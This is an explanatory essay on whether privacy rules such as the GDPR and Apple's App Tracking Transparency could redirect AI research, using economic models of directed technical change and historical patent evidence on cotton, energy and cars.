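# Can Restricting Data Access Steer Which AI Capabilities Get Built?

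## What data rules restrict, and what steering research would mean

Data access rules are laws and platform policies that limit which records about people a company may collect, combine, keep or use. The two best known are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018, and App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which Apple has imposed on apps for its phones and tablets since April 2021. Both exist to protect privacy. They may also affect what technology gets built, because companies that forecast people's behaviour, often to sell advertising, train their systems on these records.

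Some people would welcome that side effect and want to strengthen it. They think too much AI research goes into predicting and changing what individuals click on, buy or believe, and they want the effort to go elsewhere. Whether anyone should steer research is a separate question, but restricting data looks like a convenient way to do it. The research needs data, governments already regulate it, and legislators can write a rule about records without having to define a manipulative machine.

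A company short of data can do less research, learn to get the same results from fewer records, find records that the rule does not cover, or build something else. Only the last response counts as *steering*, which means changing which capabilities get built.

### The GDPR: a higher price for data

The GDPR covers all data relating to a person, including online identifiers with no name attached. A company may use such data only if it has one of six legal bases. According to Johnson's literature review, *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, three of these matter to most firms. One is contract, which lets an online shop process a customer's address to ship a parcel. Another is "legitimate interest", the most flexible, which requires the company to weigh its own interest against the customer's privacy and document the result.

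The third is consent, which a person must give through an unambiguous act, such as ticking a box (a pre-ticked box does not count). They must agree to each purpose separately and be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, argue that the drafters distrusted click-through consent, and that the requirements make consent unworkable in many settings as a way to legalise data use.

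Even with a legal basis, a company may process personal data only for a specific purpose that it has told people about, a rule that the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* calls *purpose limitation*. Under *data minimisation*, it may collect only the data that purpose requires. A shop that holds an address for shipping therefore cannot simply use it in a model that predicts which customers will switch to a competitor. Article 5 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR's formal text, prohibits later uses only if they are "incompatible" with the original purpose, and it treats scientific research and statistics as compatible, subject to safeguards. People also have a right to erasure, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describes as deletion on request where no legitimate reason remains to keep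 the data.

Fines made companies pay attention. In 2017 the French regulator fined Facebook for tracking users, imposing the largest penalty it then could, which Hoofnagle and colleagues put at €150,000. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, and in May 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, received a fine of €1.2 billion for processing Europeans' data in the United States. Fines that large are unusual. Johnson cites a public tracker that listed 1,279 fines by September 2022, most for €10,000 or less. For a small firm, lawyers and paperwork probably cost more than the expected penalty.

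The GDPR mostly makes personal data more expensive to use. A company can still use the records, but each use carries legal risk and requires staff time and documentation. The regulation also somewhat reduces the supply of data through minimisation, deletion and refused consent.

Data rules burden some companies more than others. Hoofnagle and colleagues argue that the GDPR favours companies with a direct relationship to their customers over advertising firms that get their data second-hand. They even expect some businesses to use more data than before, because in complying they learn what their records are worth. If they are right, the GDPR partly moves data work in-house rather than discouraging it.

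Using personal data may soon become easier for AI developers in particular. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data but would allow sensitive data to be used in AI training, with safeguards. The text would also let companies develop and run AI systems on personal data under legitimate interest, without asking for consent, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, though the legal grounds for doing so are disputed, so the main change would be less legal risk. None of this is law yet, and Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027.

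### App Tracking Transparency: a smaller supply

Apple's rule is much narrower. Each Apple device has an advertising identifier, a string of characters that apps from different companies can use to tell that their records concern the same device. Under ATT, an app must ask permission through a system prompt before it tracks someone. If the person refuses, the app receives a string of zeros instead of the identifier.

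Apple's *Explore App Tracking Transparency*, a 2022 talk for developers, explains what counts as "tracking" with an invented app for finding nearby places. If a user searches for waffles and the app later shows her an advertisement for a breakfast place, that isn't tracking, because the app used only its own data. It still isn't tracking if the app adds what the same company learned from a second app it owns, such as that she likes tacos. But suppose another company's food delivery app shares her email address and the fact that she orders late at night. The first app needs her permission to combine this with her waffle search and advertise an all-day breakfast restaurant, even if the email address is scrambled before matching. Apple also forbids apps to withhold features from people who refuse. Even if the user has agreed to tracking, it bans "fingerprinting", which means recognising a device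 from its settings, location or network connection.

This cuts supply, because nobody can pay Apple to unlock the identifier of someone who has refused. The trackable share of American users fell from 72.6 percent before the prompt to 17.9 percent after it, according to *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue also falls, because targeted advertisements earn more than broad campaigns.

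The rule does not cover *first-party data*, the data a company collects from people using its own service. Apple has a great deal of it. In 2022 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, reached the preliminary view that ATT did not restrict Apple from combining data across its own products.

That investigation ended in August 2026 with Apple agreeing to change the prompt. The new version must be neutral in wording and appearance, and the changes will apply in almost all EU countries (Reuters, *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*). It drops the warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", and gives app publishers up to 4,000 characters to make their case (PPC Land, 2026). Developers across the EU can adopt the new prompt from iOS 27.2, and in some countries they must (Mendes, 2026, *iOS 27.2 lets developers use an alternative App Tracking Transparency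 prompt*). The same update will also let apps ask again a year after a refusal (Rijo, 2026, *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*). More Europeans may consent as a result, so findings from ATT's first years may not apply to the current rule in Europe.

### Advertising bans for children: less revenue

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, forbids platforms to show ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. This makes data about those users less valuable, because platforms cannot earn targeted-advertising money from their profiles, but it does not reduce the amount of data available or make it more expensive to collect. The ban itself does not stop a platform from recording what a fifteen-year-old watches, or from using that record to pick the next video, though the GDPR still applies to both.

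### Prediction and persuasion are different abilities

Predicting behaviour and influencing it rely on different data, so they need to be considered separately, though people who want to redirect this research tend to mention them together.

*Behavioural prediction* is forecasting what a person will click, buy, choose or believe. The app in Apple's example does this when it guesses that someone who likes waffles and orders food late will tap on an advertisement for all-day breakfast. To guess better, it needs more records of what she and people like her have done. The test of a forecast is whether it matches what people went on to do. A forecaster can pass that test perfectly without influencing anyone, since she may have been going to eat at the advertised restaurant anyway.

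*Persuasion capability* is a system's measured power to change people's beliefs or actions. To measure it in a chatbot that argues for charging drivers to enter a city centre, researchers could randomly assign half of 1,000 residents to talk with the chatbot and the other half to chat about something unrelated, then ask everyone whether they support the charge. If 46 percent of the first group say yes and 40 percent of the second, the chatbot has moved opinion by 6 percentage points. It might do this while knowing nothing about the individual residents and being very bad at guessing who already supported the charge. It needs facts, arguments and fluent language, and its developers would need a record of which conversations changed people's minds if they wanted to improve it.

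A rule like ATT removes much of the data the breakfast forecaster uses, but none that the chatbot needs. Personalised persuasion combines the two abilities, since the system predicts which argument will work on a particular person. Experiments are needed to determine how much personal data helps with this.

### Four things a rule can change

Research can change in at least four ways, so the question "Did the rule change AI research?" is too vague to answer. Suppose a company has a team that forecasts what shoppers will buy, and different rules apply to the company one at a time.

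*Volume* is how much research the company does. Suppose each project costs €250,000 and the budget is €3 million, enough for twelve projects. If a new rule requires a €50,000 outside audit of every project, the budget covers only ten. The team still uses the same techniques for the same job, and its forecasts end up as good as they would have been without the rule, but it takes longer to get there.

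*Method* is the set of techniques. Suppose the rule instead requires the company to replace customers' names with codes before analysis, a practice called pseudonymisation that the GDPR encourages. The engineers have to rebuild their software, but they can still forecast each customer's purchases as accurately as before.

*Purpose* is what the work is for. The ban on profiling-based advertising to minors could change only the purpose, if the company took the model that chose advertisements for teenagers and used it to choose which products to show them on its home page.

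*Ability* is what the resulting system can do. Suppose the company must delete every purchase record after 30 days. Its team, algorithm and goal stay the same, but its model never trains on records from two Decembers, so it cannot learn how a customer's Christmas shopping repeats from year to year.

Real rules, unlike these, usually change several outcomes at once, but steering is about ability. A change of purpose can be an early sign of steering, since teams with a new aim often end up building different things, but the teenagers' home page shows that ability can stay the same when the purpose changes. Volume is the easiest of the four outcomes to measure, but also the easiest to misread. If a company cuts its research from 100 projects to 90, and its prediction projects from 40 to 36, it does less work on prediction, but prediction is still 40% of its research.

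### How researchers isolate the effect of a rule

Research changes for many reasons, and a simple before-and-after comparison blames or credits the rule for all of them. The usual remedy is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group that the rule affects with the change over the same period in a group that it does not. It takes four numbers. Here are some invented ones, for the average number of data projects per firm:

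| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the EU | 20 | 22 | +2 |
| Firms elsewhere | 18 | 25 | +7 |

European firms added two projects per firm after the rule, while firms elsewhere added seven. The estimated effect of the rule is 2 minus 7, a loss of five projects per firm. The loss doesn't show up in the European figures alone, since those firms run more projects than before.

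The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first, called *parallel trends*, is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. If a recession in Europe made each firm there lose two projects, the rule was responsible for only three of the five.

The second is that the rule did not affect the comparison group, which is hard to defend for the GDPR. As Johnson points out, the regulation also binds foreign companies that target people in the EU, such as a Canadian shop that ships there, and some international firms applied their new practices worldwide because it was cheaper to treat all customers alike. Suppose the firms outside Europe each had three fewer projects as a result. Without the GDPR they would have gone from 18 to 28, a rise of ten, and the true effect in Europe would be a loss of eight, but the study would still report a loss of five.

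The estimate may also be too small because firms had two years between the law's adoption and the day it applied. Any that adjusted early made the "before" figure closer to the "after" one. The method also estimates the effect only on the outcome the researcher chose to count, which in the table is volume. The numbers would look the same whether the European firms had dropped their work on prediction or kept all of it and dropped something else.

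## What economic theory predicts when data becomes scarce

Economists studied how scarcity affects invention in the context of labour and energy long before anyone applied the idea to personal data. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) traces the idea to John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when an input becomes relatively expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. In 1962, H. J. Habakkuk used the idea to explain why technology advanced faster in the United States than in Britain in the nineteenth century. American workers were scarce and expensive, so manufacturers had more reason to replace them with machines.

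The modern theory of *directed technical change* explains how prices, input supplies and market sizes determine which technologies people invent. It gives some conditions under which restricting data access would lead researchers to learn to do the same task with fewer records, and others under which they would switch to a different task.

### The price effect and the market-size effect

The standard model comes from *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002). In this model, profit-seeking inventors each develop a tool, hold a monopoly on it and sell it to companies. Each tool works with one of two inputs, which could be two types of worker, or data (D) and computing (C). Some inventions, such as a training method that learns from fewer examples, are then *data-augmenting*, which means they get more out of each record. Others, such as software that trains the same model on fewer chips,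 are computing-augmenting.

When data becomes scarce, what companies make with it becomes more valuable, so they will pay more for a tool that helps them make it. This *price effect* draws inventors towards the scarce input. But the tool also has less data to work on, so companies have less use for it. This *market-size effect* draws inventors towards abundant inputs instead. In the lecture slides *Directed Technological Change* (2016), Acemoglu expects the market-size effect to be stronger in many cases.

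Which effect is larger depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily companies can replace one input with another. If data becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to computing, companies use σ percent less data per unit of computing. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, so companies struggle to do without data and spend a larger share of their budget on it. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and companies switch to computing so readily that data's share falls.

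If technology has not yet changed, the profit from data-augmenting inventions relative to computing-augmenting ones is proportional to

(D/C)^(−1/σ) × (D/C)

where the first term is the price effect and the second is the market-size effect. Inventors move into whichever kind pays better. As they do, they make that kind of tool more plentiful and less profitable, and they stop moving when both kinds pay equally well again. At that point the level of data-augmenting technology relative to computing-augmenting technology is proportional to

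(D/C)^(σ−1)

Suppose a rule removes a quarter of the data and leaves computing unchanged, so D/C falls to 0.75 of its original value. The table shows the consequences for two values of σ. The lower value, 0.4, is close to economists' estimates for data and computing in firms.

| What changes, as a multiple of its old level | σ = 0.4 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price effect | 2.05 | 1.15 |
| Market-size effect | 0.75 | 0.75 |
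| Relative profit from data-augmenting inventions, at first | 1.54 | 0.87 |
| Relative data-augmenting technology, in the end | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| Relative effective data, in the end | 0.89 | 0.56 |

When σ is 0.4, the price effect dominates. Data-augmenting inventions become 54 percent more profitable relative to the alternative, so research shifts toward saving data until the technology ratio is about 19 percent higher. When σ is 2, companies can easily use computing instead of data, so the price of data rises little and the market-size effect dominates. Research then shifts away from data-augmenting inventions, and the technology ratio falls by 25 percent. If σ were exactly 1, the two effects would cancel and the ratio would not change.

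The last row is the number of remaining records multiplied by how much the new tools get out of each one. When σ is 0.4, a company that loses 25 percent of its data has only 11 percent less effective data, because data-saving research offsets more than half of the loss. As σ approaches zero, research offsets almost all of it.

When σ is 2, effective data falls by 44 percent, but this does less damage than it seems to because computing can substitute for much of the data. In both cases, a forecaster of shoppers' purchases would still forecast purchases. The two-input model describes a change of method, perhaps with some loss of ability.

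### Scarce data loses some of its value in either case

Technology is biased towards an input if it raises the value of one more unit of that input relative to the others. In both cases, inventors always respond to an input becoming more abundant by developing technology that is biased towards it, and to an input becoming scarcer by developing technology that is biased against it. Acemoglu calls this *weak equilibrium bias*.

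When σ = 0.4, inventors develop more data-augmenting tools, but these tools make an additional record less valuable relative to computing. Suppose a new method makes 80 records as useful as 100 were under the old one. If extra accuracy is worth little without extra computing, a company with the new method gains less from another record. In the example, with σ at 0.4, the price of data relative to computing roughly doubles when the rule takes effect, then settles at 58 percent above its old level after inventors respond. With σ at 2, it rises by 15 percent and then returns to its old level. If σ were higher still, the relative price of data would end up lower than before the rule.

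If companies want less data some years after a privacy law, researchers can't tell from that alone whether the companies learned to use data better or gave up on it.

### When scarcity increases invention, and when it reduces it

The predictions so far concern the ratio of data-augmenting to computing-augmenting technology, which can rise even while companies do less research of both kinds. In a 2010 paper on the level of technology, Acemoglu proves that labour scarcity leads to more advanced technology if the technology is *strongly labour-saving*, meaning that better technology lowers the value of an additional worker. If better technology raises that value, labour scarcity slows progress.

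Labour scarcity can discourage invention because it also harms inventors' customers. When workers are scarce, fewer can use a new machine, and the companies that would buy it make less profit. Most standard models of economic growth assume that technology makes workers more valuable, so they predict that labour scarcity discourages invention, the opposite of what Habakkuk thought.

Applied to data, the same test is whether a better tool lowers the value of an additional record. If doubling both inputs doubles output, data-augmenting tools lower that value only when data earns less than (1−σ)/σ times as much as computing. When σ is 0.4, this limit is 1.5, so scarcity stimulates data-augmenting research as long as data earns less than one and a half times as much as computing. When σ is 0.8, data must earn less than a quarter as much as computing. A σ below 1 therefore does not guarantee that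 scarcity will increase the absolute amount of data-saving research.

Technology that replaces an input outright passes the test more easily. Acemoglu finds that in models where machines take over workers' tasks, technology tends to be labour-saving. The equivalent for data would be software that simulates customers, so a company could train a system on invented purchases instead of real ones.

Rules that raise the price of an input can have the same effect as rules that reduce its supply. In a numerical example from Acemoglu, a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5. Employers cut the number of workers by almost half, and the level of technology that shifts tasks from workers to capital rises from 0.75 to 0.80 on the model's scale. By this logic, the GDPR, which mainly makes data more expensive, could redirect research in the same way as ATT, which removes data. The two kinds of rules are equivalent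 as long as companies use less of an input when its price rises, even after their technology has adjusted.

These effects do not make scarcity beneficial. In the minimum-wage example, total output can rise or fall. Acemoglu shows that when companies choose their own technology in a fully competitive market without knowledge spillovers, scarcity cannot push them into a method that would have been better even before the scarcity, because they would already have been using it. A company that adopts a data-saving technique only because of a privacy rule may just be limiting its losses from that rule.

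### Adding a second capability

Restricting data can steer research only if there is another technology to work on instead. Suppose advertisers can buy two services. One uses tracking data to predict what a person will buy. The other analyses the article the person is reading and picks a matching advertisement, which requires no personal data. Companies can do research to improve either service.

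*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) uses a model with this structure to study climate policy. Scientists choose whether to work in a dirty sector or a clean one. In one version, the dirty sector burns a resource, such as oil, that becomes more expensive as it runs out. The effect on research depends on a different elasticity, ε, which measures how easily one sector's output replaces the other's. Rising oil prices move research to the clean sector if ε is above 1 and to the dirty sector if ε is below 1.

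With tracking data in the place of oil, a rise in its price multiplies the relative profit from research on page analysis by

(price increase)^(data's share of costs × (ε−1))

Suppose the price of tracking data doubles, and data makes up a fifth of the cost of predicting purchases. If advertisers readily switch between purchase prediction and page analysis (ε = 3), research on page analysis becomes 32 percent more profitable relative to research on prediction. In this case, restricting data cuts research on the capability that needs it.

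Now suppose the second capability is software that writes special offers for customers the first predicts are about to leave. Companies want both together, so ε might be 0.5. The same rise in the price of data then makes research on the offer-writing software about 7 percent less profitable relative to research on the predictions. Companies still need the predictions, so they spend a larger share of their money on them, and this draws research toward the capability the rule was meant to hold back.

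The oil model leaves out data-saving research because it assumes that the resource keeps a constant share of the dirty sector's costs. Once researchers can also look for ways to predict purchases from fewer records, the two elasticities have opposing effects. A high ε shifts research towards page analysis. A low σ makes data-saving techniques worth inventing, and each successful technique makes predictions cheaper again, which weakens the incentive to switch to page analysis. If the techniques are good enough, the company rebuilds the old capability with less data, and the rule changes only how that capability is built. Steering works best where a different capability can satisfy the same customers and nobody can find a good way to use less data.

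Capabilities that all use the scarce input can also respond differently from one another. The 2010 paper includes a model of an economy in which many sectors hire from the same pool of workers. When workers become scarce, every sector employs fewer, but technology advances in the sectors where it saves labour and declines in those where it makes labour more valuable. A general shortage of personal data might likewise speed up work on fraud detection, if simulated transactions can replace real ones well, and slow work on film recommendation, if nothing can replace records of what people watched.

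### When a temporary push lasts

Researchers build on earlier work, and this can keep a field going after the original reason for working on it has disappeared. In the 2012 model, a successful scientist improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage, so success is worth more in a sector where the machines are already good. This is a third influence alongside the price and market-size effects. If ε is above 1, the three together draw research to the more advanced sector, which keeps it ahead, a pattern economists call *path dependence*.

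Suppose prediction from tracking data is twice as advanced as page analysis, ε is 3, and tools account for a third of the value of what each service produces. Research on page analysis is then about 40 percent as profitable as research on prediction, and in this model every scientist works on prediction. Now suppose a government pays them to switch, and page analysis improves by 10 percent a year while prediction stands still. After eight years, page analysis is far enough ahead that scientists keep working on it without the payments. If the government stops paying after five years, page analysis is only 81 percent as advanced as prediction, so the scientists return to prediction and the gap widens again.

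If the government waits another four years to act, and prediction improves by 10 percent a year in that time, the payments have to continue for twelve years instead of eight.

A data rule has to overcome the same lead, and making data more expensive may be a weak way to do it. In the advertising example, the doubling in price would raise the relative profit of page analysis from 40 percent to about 53 percent, but nobody would switch to it until the price rose roughly tenfold. These numbers are invented, and real research is never so all-or-nothing, but they show how a rule can raise costs noticeably without changing the direction of research. Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about carbon taxes. They recommend a tax to deal with current pollution and a separate subsidy to steer research, because a tax high enough to do both would usually reduce production too much. Likewise,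 a rule strict enough to protect privacy may not be strict enough to redirect research.

If ε is below 1, research favours the less advanced sector, so the effect of a temporary subsidy fades. Once the payments end, scientists return to whichever field has fallen behind, and their long-run division between the two is the same as it would have been without the policy. Path dependence is also weaker if advances in one field help the other. The basic climate model assumes that they don't, which is reasonable for oil drilling and solar panels but less so for AI, where researchers use many of the same training methods for different purposes. Someone who has spent eight years on page analysis may have found techniques that also improve predictions of what people buy.

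People may keep using the older capability even after research has permanently shifted away from it. When ε is only a little above 1 (below 1.5 in the example), the abandoned sector's output keeps growing even though its technology has stopped improving. Better clean technology makes the whole economy richer, and a richer economy buys more of everything, including dirty energy.

There is some evidence of path dependence. *Green innovation and the transition toward a clean economy* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on energy and climate, reports it in firms' choices between green and dirty innovation. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) estimates both the ease of substitution and the strength of path dependence for industrial automation, medical research and car engines. It does not cover personal data, so anyone who applies the model to privacy rules has to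 guess at least one of the numbers the answer depends on.

### How well the model fits data

One company's use of data doesn't prevent another company from using it, as it would with workers or oil. Ten companies can each train models on the same purchase history to forecast sales, detect fraud and plan deliveries. The market for a data-saving tool therefore depends on how many times companies use records, rather than on how many records exist. When users refuse tracking under ATT, the number of uses falls sharply, though the number of records may barely change.

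Under the GDPR's purpose limitation, the same data, such as the delivery addresses a shop holds, can be plentiful for one capability and scarce for another. This suits the two-capability version of the model rather well, because that version requires an input that is costly in only one sector, whereas a general shortage of data would affect both.

The models also assume a market in which everyone pays the same price for an input. But most companies collect their own data and never buy or sell it, so a rule can take most of one company's data and leave another company's untouched. The company that lost its data has the strongest reason to invent techniques that need less of it, but may no longer have the money to do so. If it succeeds, the techniques can spread to companies that kept their data, and those companies might then predict behaviour better than they did before the rule. The models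 cannot represent this because they assume that all companies in a sector are identical.

D is also a single number, so it doesn't capture which records are lost. Losing a random quarter of a billion purchase records would probably do little harm to a forecast. But people who refuse tracking may shop differently from people who accept it, and a model trained only on those who accept could be wrong about everyone else. The harm might then be much greater than a 25 percent fall in D suggests, and a technique that extracts more from the remaining records would not repair it.

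The supply of data isn't fixed, since people create records by using a service. If a rule makes recommendations worse and some users leave, the company also loses their future records, and the shortage grows.

Finally, the formula depends on the ratio of data to computing, D/C. A company that keeps all its data and buys a third more computing sees D/C fall to 0.75, just as it would if it lost a quarter of its data. AI companies have been adding computing for years, so they would have had a growing incentive to save data even without privacy rules. A company that publishes a data-saving method after 2018 may be responding to the GDPR, to its own increase in computing, or to both.

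### An early claim about privacy rules

Years before the GDPR, Goldfarb and Tucker (2012) argued in *Privacy and Innovation* that privacy rules "directly influence the direction and rate of innovation" and that governments should treat privacy policy as part of innovation policy. They drew on studies of advertising and of hospitals.

"Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising" examines the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law that made it harder to track people across websites. It uses survey answers from 3.3 million people about 9,596 advertising campaigns, each of which showed the advertisement to some people and a public service announcement to others. After European countries adopted the law, advertisements there became 65 percent less effective at raising people's stated intent to buy the product, relative to other countries. When Europeans visited websites outside Europe, which had not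 changed their practices, the advertisements worked as well as before.

The damage was greatest on websites with general content, such as news. Visitors to a travel or parenting website have obvious interests, so advertising there depends less on tracking data. Goldfarb and Tucker inferred that publishers might move from political news to subjects such as travel, and that advertisers might use larger, more intrusive ads. The two-capability model predicts this substitution when ε is high.

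The hospital evidence looks more like a market-size effect. Electronic patient records are more useful to a hospital if it can exchange them with its neighbours. In American states without privacy laws on health data, a hospital became about 13 percentage points more likely to adopt electronic records for every five local hospitals that had them. In states with such laws, the increase was about 7 points, and the laws reduced overall adoption by more than 24 percent. Developers of software for exchanging records therefore had a smaller market in those states.

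One study measured how well advertisements worked, and the other measured how many hospitals bought a technology that had existed since the 1970s. Neither measured invention, so the claim about the direction of innovation is an inference from changed incentives, though a reasonable one. The changes that Goldfarb and Tucker expected in advertising are also modest. Replacing political news with travel articles gives a publisher another way to reach likely buyers, and using a larger banner requires no new capability.

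## What happened to invention when cotton, energy and fuel became costly

Economists who study older industries can measure invention more directly than Goldfarb and Tucker did, by counting patents. Patent counts are an imperfect measure, since some inventors prefer secrecy and most patents turn out to be worth little. But patent offices date each application and sort it by type of technology, so researchers can see what inventors worked on after an input became scarce.

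### Cotton: better machines for a worse fibre

In 1860 British mills got 77 percent of their raw cotton from the United States and 17 percent from India. When the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports, and the British industry's output fell by as much as half. India sent more cotton, and its share of British imports reached 74 percent in 1862. But Indian cotton was hard to use. The seeds were small and clung to the plant, the fibres were short, and the bales arrived tightly compressed and full of leaves and dirt, some of which traders had added to increase the weight.

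To see how inventors responded, Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, sorted British patents from 1855 to 1876 into 22 types of machinery for preparing and spinning cotton. Three types dealt with the problems of Indian cotton: gins, which separate fibre from seed; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the compressed fibre; and carding devices that remove dirt. Before the war, these made up 4 to 6 percent of the patents. Their share rose above 15 percent during the war, peaked in 1863, and was back at 6 percent by 1867.

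Patents for the three types roughly tripled relative to the other 19, according to a difference-in-differences estimate. To check whether this was due to chance, Hanlon repeated the calculation for every possible set of three types, 1,540 in all, and almost none showed as large an increase. Valuable patents, meaning those whose owners paid a renewal fee after three years, rose at least as much, though there were few of them and the estimate is less certain.

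The inventions also reached the mills. Dobson & Barlow, a large maker of textile machines, had sold no gins before the war, then went through four gin designs in four years. It also took orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines. By Hanlon's rough calculation, mills lost 22 percent of the weight of Indian cotton as waste in 1862, but only 16 to 18 percent by 1866–68. Waste from other cotton, most of it American, stayed near 10 percent.

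So inventors improved the use of American cotton's substitute rather than finding ways to make American cotton go further, as the market-size effect predicts when one input can easily replace another. If data worked the same way, companies cut off from tracking data would develop better techniques for using some other kind of record, while their techniques for using tracking data would stay about the same.

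Indian cotton at first became much cheaper relative to American cotton, as expected when mills suddenly have to rely on an inferior fibre that is now relatively plentiful. Its relative price began to recover in October 1862, regained its pre-war level in 1863, and stayed there or higher until the mid-1870s, even though Indian cotton remained far more abundant than before. This was probably because new machines had made Indian cotton worth more to the mills. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but the quantities were too small to attract much invention, and their relative prices mostly stayed low.

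In the standard model, relative prices recover fully when the elasticity of substitution is about 2. An earlier estimate for Indian and American cotton was very close to that, at 1.96. Hanlon's own estimates are above 5.5 but very imprecise, so the prices support the theory but don't test it closely. He also cannot rule out that machine makers discovered improvements by building more machines for Indian cotton, rather than because they expected higher profits from inventing them. The distinction matters little for steering research by restricting an input, because the industry gets better at using the substitute either way.

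Specialist machine makers helped the mills, which had lost half their output, by doing much of the inventing. People also had more reason to invest in adapting because the shortage looked likely to last. Many doubted that the South could grow as much cotton without slavery, and in August 1862 *The Economist* warned that supplies might be smaller and costlier "perhaps for ever". A company that expects the EU to relax its data rules in a year or two has less reason to invest in working around them.

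The return to 6 percent by 1867 suggests that a four-year shock did little to change the long-run direction of research. Romero's *Imperial Threads* studies a longer-lasting incentive in Spain, where an 1882 trade agreement and an 1891 tariff reform together gave cotton mills a captive market in the colonies. At the peak, cotton gained 13.5 patents per category relative to other fibres, and much of the increase came after Spain lost its colonies in 1898. The cases are not directly comparable, because the Spanish mills gained a market rather than losing an input. But the longer incentive may have given inventors time to build up knowledge that kept them working on cotton after it ended.

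### Energy: a quick response that faded early

The oil crises of the 1970s raised the price of energy, which almost every industry uses. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to estimate how energy prices affected energy-efficient inventions. He found that higher prices had a strongly significant positive effect, as did the quality of the existing knowledge that inventors could build on.

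Popp's 1999 draft of the same study explains why he measured each technology's share of successful American patent applications rather than its number of patents. The total swung widely for unrelated reasons, from about 55,000 in 1971 to 32,000 in 1985 and 59,000 in 1990, so a count of energy patents could have fallen in the early 1980s even if inventors had become more interested in energy. The share avoids this problem, though it can rise while people invent less overall.

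The response was statistically clear but small, at least in the short run. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) gives Popp's short-run elasticity as 0.06, so a 10 percent rise in energy prices increased the share of these patents by 0.6 percent. At that rate, doubling energy prices would raise a 5 percent share to only about 5.2 percent.

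Energy prices peaked in 1981, but patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, when political support for energy research was at its highest. Popp therefore doubts that a loss of support explains the decline. He argues instead that inventors had used up the easier ideas. He judged how useful earlier patents were by how often later ones cited them, and found that returns to research diminished over time. When he left this measure out, the estimated effect of prices was too small, because inventors were responding to both high prices and a shrinking stock of good ideas.

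In *Lessons From Patents*, Popp (2003) concludes that price increases should raise research on conservation immediately, but not necessarily for long. Data-saving research could follow the same course. In a study of only the first two years after a privacy law, researchers might find a burst of invention and wrongly expect it to continue, while a study that began in year six might miss the burst.

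Energy prices can also change what inventors work on without changing how fast they work. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, studied air conditioners and gas water heaters. The overall rate of innovation in these products did not appear to depend on energy prices or regulations. But Popp reports that, of the influences examined in the study, energy prices did the most to encourage advances in energy efficiency. People still bought air conditioners, but manufacturers put more of their effort into reducing the electricity each one used. The equivalent for a data rule would be a change in research methods without a change in the volume of research.

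### Cars: research moves to a rival technology

Aghion and colleagues asked whether expensive fuel leads car companies to improve the petrol engine or to develop alternatives. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as "clean" and patents on internal combustion engines as "dirty". To exclude minor inventions, they counted only inventions patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan. This left 6,419 clean patents and 18,652 dirty ones.

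The oil price is much the same everywhere, but fuel taxes differ between countries, so companies that sell in different places face different fuel prices. Aghion and colleagues estimated each company's exposure from where it had taken out patents between 1965 and 1985. If two thirds of a company's patents were American and one third German, changes in American fuel prices counted twice as much as changes in German ones, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. The researchers then followed 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005.

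When a company faced 10 percent higher fuel prices, it filed about 10 percent more clean patents the following year and about 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Higher electricity prices appeared to have the opposite effect, though that estimate is less precise. This difference makes general concern about the climate a less likely explanation, since such concern would probably have raised both prices.

Aghion and colleagues call some of the "dirty" patents "grey" because they cover fuel-saving devices, such as better injection systems. These are the closest equivalent to data-saving techniques. When grey patents are counted separately, a 10 percent increase in fuel prices was associated with about 8 percent more clean patents and 8 percent fewer of the remaining engine patents. Grey patents rose by about 3 percent, too little to distinguish from no change. Expensive fuel makes saving fuel in a petrol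 car more profitable, but it also makes petrol cars less attractive to buyers, and the two effects seem to have largely offset each other.

The evidence that expensive fuel reduced engine patents is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it increased clean patents. Aghion and colleagues analysed patent counts with three methods. All three find the decline in engine patents, but one finds no rise in clean patents, though they doubt that this method's assumptions fit their data. In a shorter sample that starts in 1991, two of the three methods find no rise in clean patents.

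### How past research holds a company on course

A company's past patents strongly affected what it invented next. A company with 10 percent more past engine patents later filed 5.6 percent more new engine patents, but only 1.4 percent more clean ones. A 10 percent larger stock of clean patents led to about 3 percent more new clean patents and had no detectable effect on engine patents. These estimates account for permanent differences between companies, so they don't just reflect some companies always patenting a lot.

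Other companies' research also affected how many clean patents a company filed. It filed 2.7 percent more if others in the countries where its inventors worked had 10 percent more clean patents, and 1.7 percent fewer if they had 10 percent more engine patents.

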